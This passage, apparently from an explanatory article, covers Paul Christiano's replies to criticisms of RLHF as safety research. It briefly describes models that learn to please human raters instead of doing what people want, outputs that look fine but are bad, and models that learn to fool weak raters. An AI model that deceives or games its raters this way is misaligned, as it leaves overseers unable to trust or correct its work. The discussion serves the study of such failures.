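Other critics accept that somebody had to develop RLHF but would have left it to product teams, which need it anyway. Safety researchers could then have worked on the problems it doesn't solve, such as models that learn to please raters instead of doing what people want. Christiano replies that it is hard to study the failures of a method nobody has built, and hard to interest other researchers in them. More ambitious proposals also use parts of RLHF, especially a reward learned from expensive human judgments.

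He concedes that the other side has a good argument. The follow-up methods, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work, did not work well with models the size of GPT-3 or smaller. He had expected interesting results from models about 100 times smaller than turned out to be necessary. Safety researchers could perhaps have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale.

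Another criticism is that raters can only reward what looks good to them, so training may hide a model's problems instead of removing them. Christiano agrees that some outputs look fine but are bad. But he points out that researchers can train models without RLHF, or deliberately use weak raters and have better-informed people check the results. The second approach makes raters who miss mistakes useful, because researchers can observe what a model learns from people it can fool.

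Christiano does not regard every improvement to RLHF as safety work. He would ask whether a project addresses an important failure, for example by training a model to answer correctly when its human supervisors can't easily check the answer. Much of today's labeling aims to improve style and similar qualities. It would not meet that standard, and a developer could have reason to pay for it without being concerned about AI risk.
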